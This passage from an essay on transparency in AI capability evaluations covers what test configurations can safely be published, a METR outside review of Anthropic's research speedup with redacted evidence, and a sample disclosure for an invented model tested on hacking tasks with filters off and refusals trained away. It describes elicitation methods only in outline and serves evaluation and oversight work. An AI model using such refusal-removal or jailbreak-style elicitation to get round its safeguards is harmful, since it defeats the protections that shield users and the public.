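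Disclosing a few items on the list would be dangerous. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent works as well for a terrorist as for an evaluator, and so does a training set that removes refusals. But an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the safeguards were off, that each task had ten attempts or that two engineers searched for a month. Fear of contamination is a reason to withhold the test questions, but rarely the configuration.

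An evaluator can describe the effect of a sensitive item without disclosing the item itself. For example, the evaluator could report that a better prompt raised the score from 20% to 35% and took a specialist three days to write, so readers know roughly what kind of attacker could do the same. Commercially sensitive numbers can be given as ranges, but the ranges have to be narrow enough for the reader's purpose. If attackers can use 20 million tokens per attempt, a reader can tell that the test used at least as many from a stated budget of "30 to 100 million", but not from "10 to 100 million".

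Ranges work less well when a rival could learn something from the result itself. A company that reports how much AI speeds up its research may reveal how far ahead it is, even if it describes the method vaguely. In such cases the company can show outsiders the evidence privately.

### When only an outside evaluator sees the evidence

Anthropic has tried this with METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

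METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also published how much this estimate depended on its analytical choices. One benchmark index gave a speedup of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An evaluator could likewise report a danger score with its range over reasonable configurations, without revealing any of them in detail.

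METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its rivals move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might have judged differently.

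METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see from these disclosures how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust, although they can't check it.

The arrangement also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It's hard to see what a rival could have learned from that remark, and it would have told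 the public that the answer was close. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Private review works better if the company first lists its claims separately, so that the evaluator can say whether the hidden evidence supports each one. Anthropic's August report suits this approach because its case about misaligned models consists of numbered claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. For a single test, the company could claim, for example, "we tried 24 configurations and this one scored highest". An evaluator with the logs could confirm that in an afternoon. Judging whether 24 configurations were enough would take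 longer and depend more on opinion, so the evaluator should report that judgment separately.

Public disclosure is still needed when outsiders review an evaluation. Companies choose which evaluators to admit, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Governments can also withhold information. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. It would be sensible to publish every item that isn't dangerous or truly secret and have an outsider check the rest.

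### A sample disclosure

Here is what such a disclosure could look like for an invented model, Larch 2. Its developer takes extra precautions if a model scores at least 50%, the "alert level", on a set of hacking tasks.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | Larch 2 is below the alert level for an attacker who has it without safeguards and makes one attempt per target |
| Not claimed | That the public product is safe, that the model can't solve the tasks it failed, or that the result holds for attackers who retry |
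| Model and host | Larch 2, release of 3 November 2026, uncompressed, on the developer's own servers |
| System prompt | About 400 words; describes the task as an authorised test and tells the agent to keep trying. An outside evaluator has the full text |
| Reasoning and sampling | Highest reasoning effort, temperature 1 |
| Tools | Command line, Python, debugger and decompiler. No internet access, which staff checked before each run by trying to reach outside sites |
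| Scaffold | One agent in a public open-source scaffold (version stated), which summarises old work when the context window fills |
| Token budget | 50 million per attempt, with no time limit. Average cost $22. Of 207 failed attempts, 64 reached the cap |
| Attempts | Five independent attempts at each of 60 tasks |
| Safeguards | Filters off. Staff monitored the runs but did not interrupt any |
| Fine-tuning | Helpful-only training to remove refusals; no extra training on hacking |
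| Search effort | Two engineers for three weeks and $40,000 of compute, using 140 separate tuning tasks |
| Tried and rejected | 23 other configurations, listed with scores in an appendix. A scaffold with four agents scored 4 points lower on the tuning tasks but solved three that the chosen one missed |
| Environment | Simulated servers with no security team |
| Result, averaged over attempts | 31% (95% confidence interval 21–41%). By budget: 18% at 5 million tokens, 28% at 25 million and 31% at 50 million |
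| Result, any success in five | 26 of 60 tasks, or 43% (interval 31–56%) |
| Withheld | Task details and the full prompt, to prevent misuse and training on the test |
| Outside check | The evaluator reran 12 tasks five times each and got 20 successes, compared with 18 in the developer's runs |

A reader can now test the developer's claim. For a single attempt, the whole confidence interval lies below 50%, so the result supports the claim at this budget and for tasks like these. The score was still rising at the cap, so someone with a larger budget might do better. For attackers who retry, the relevant result is any success in five attempts. Its interval includes 50%, so the test can't rule out that Larch 2 has reached the alert level for them.
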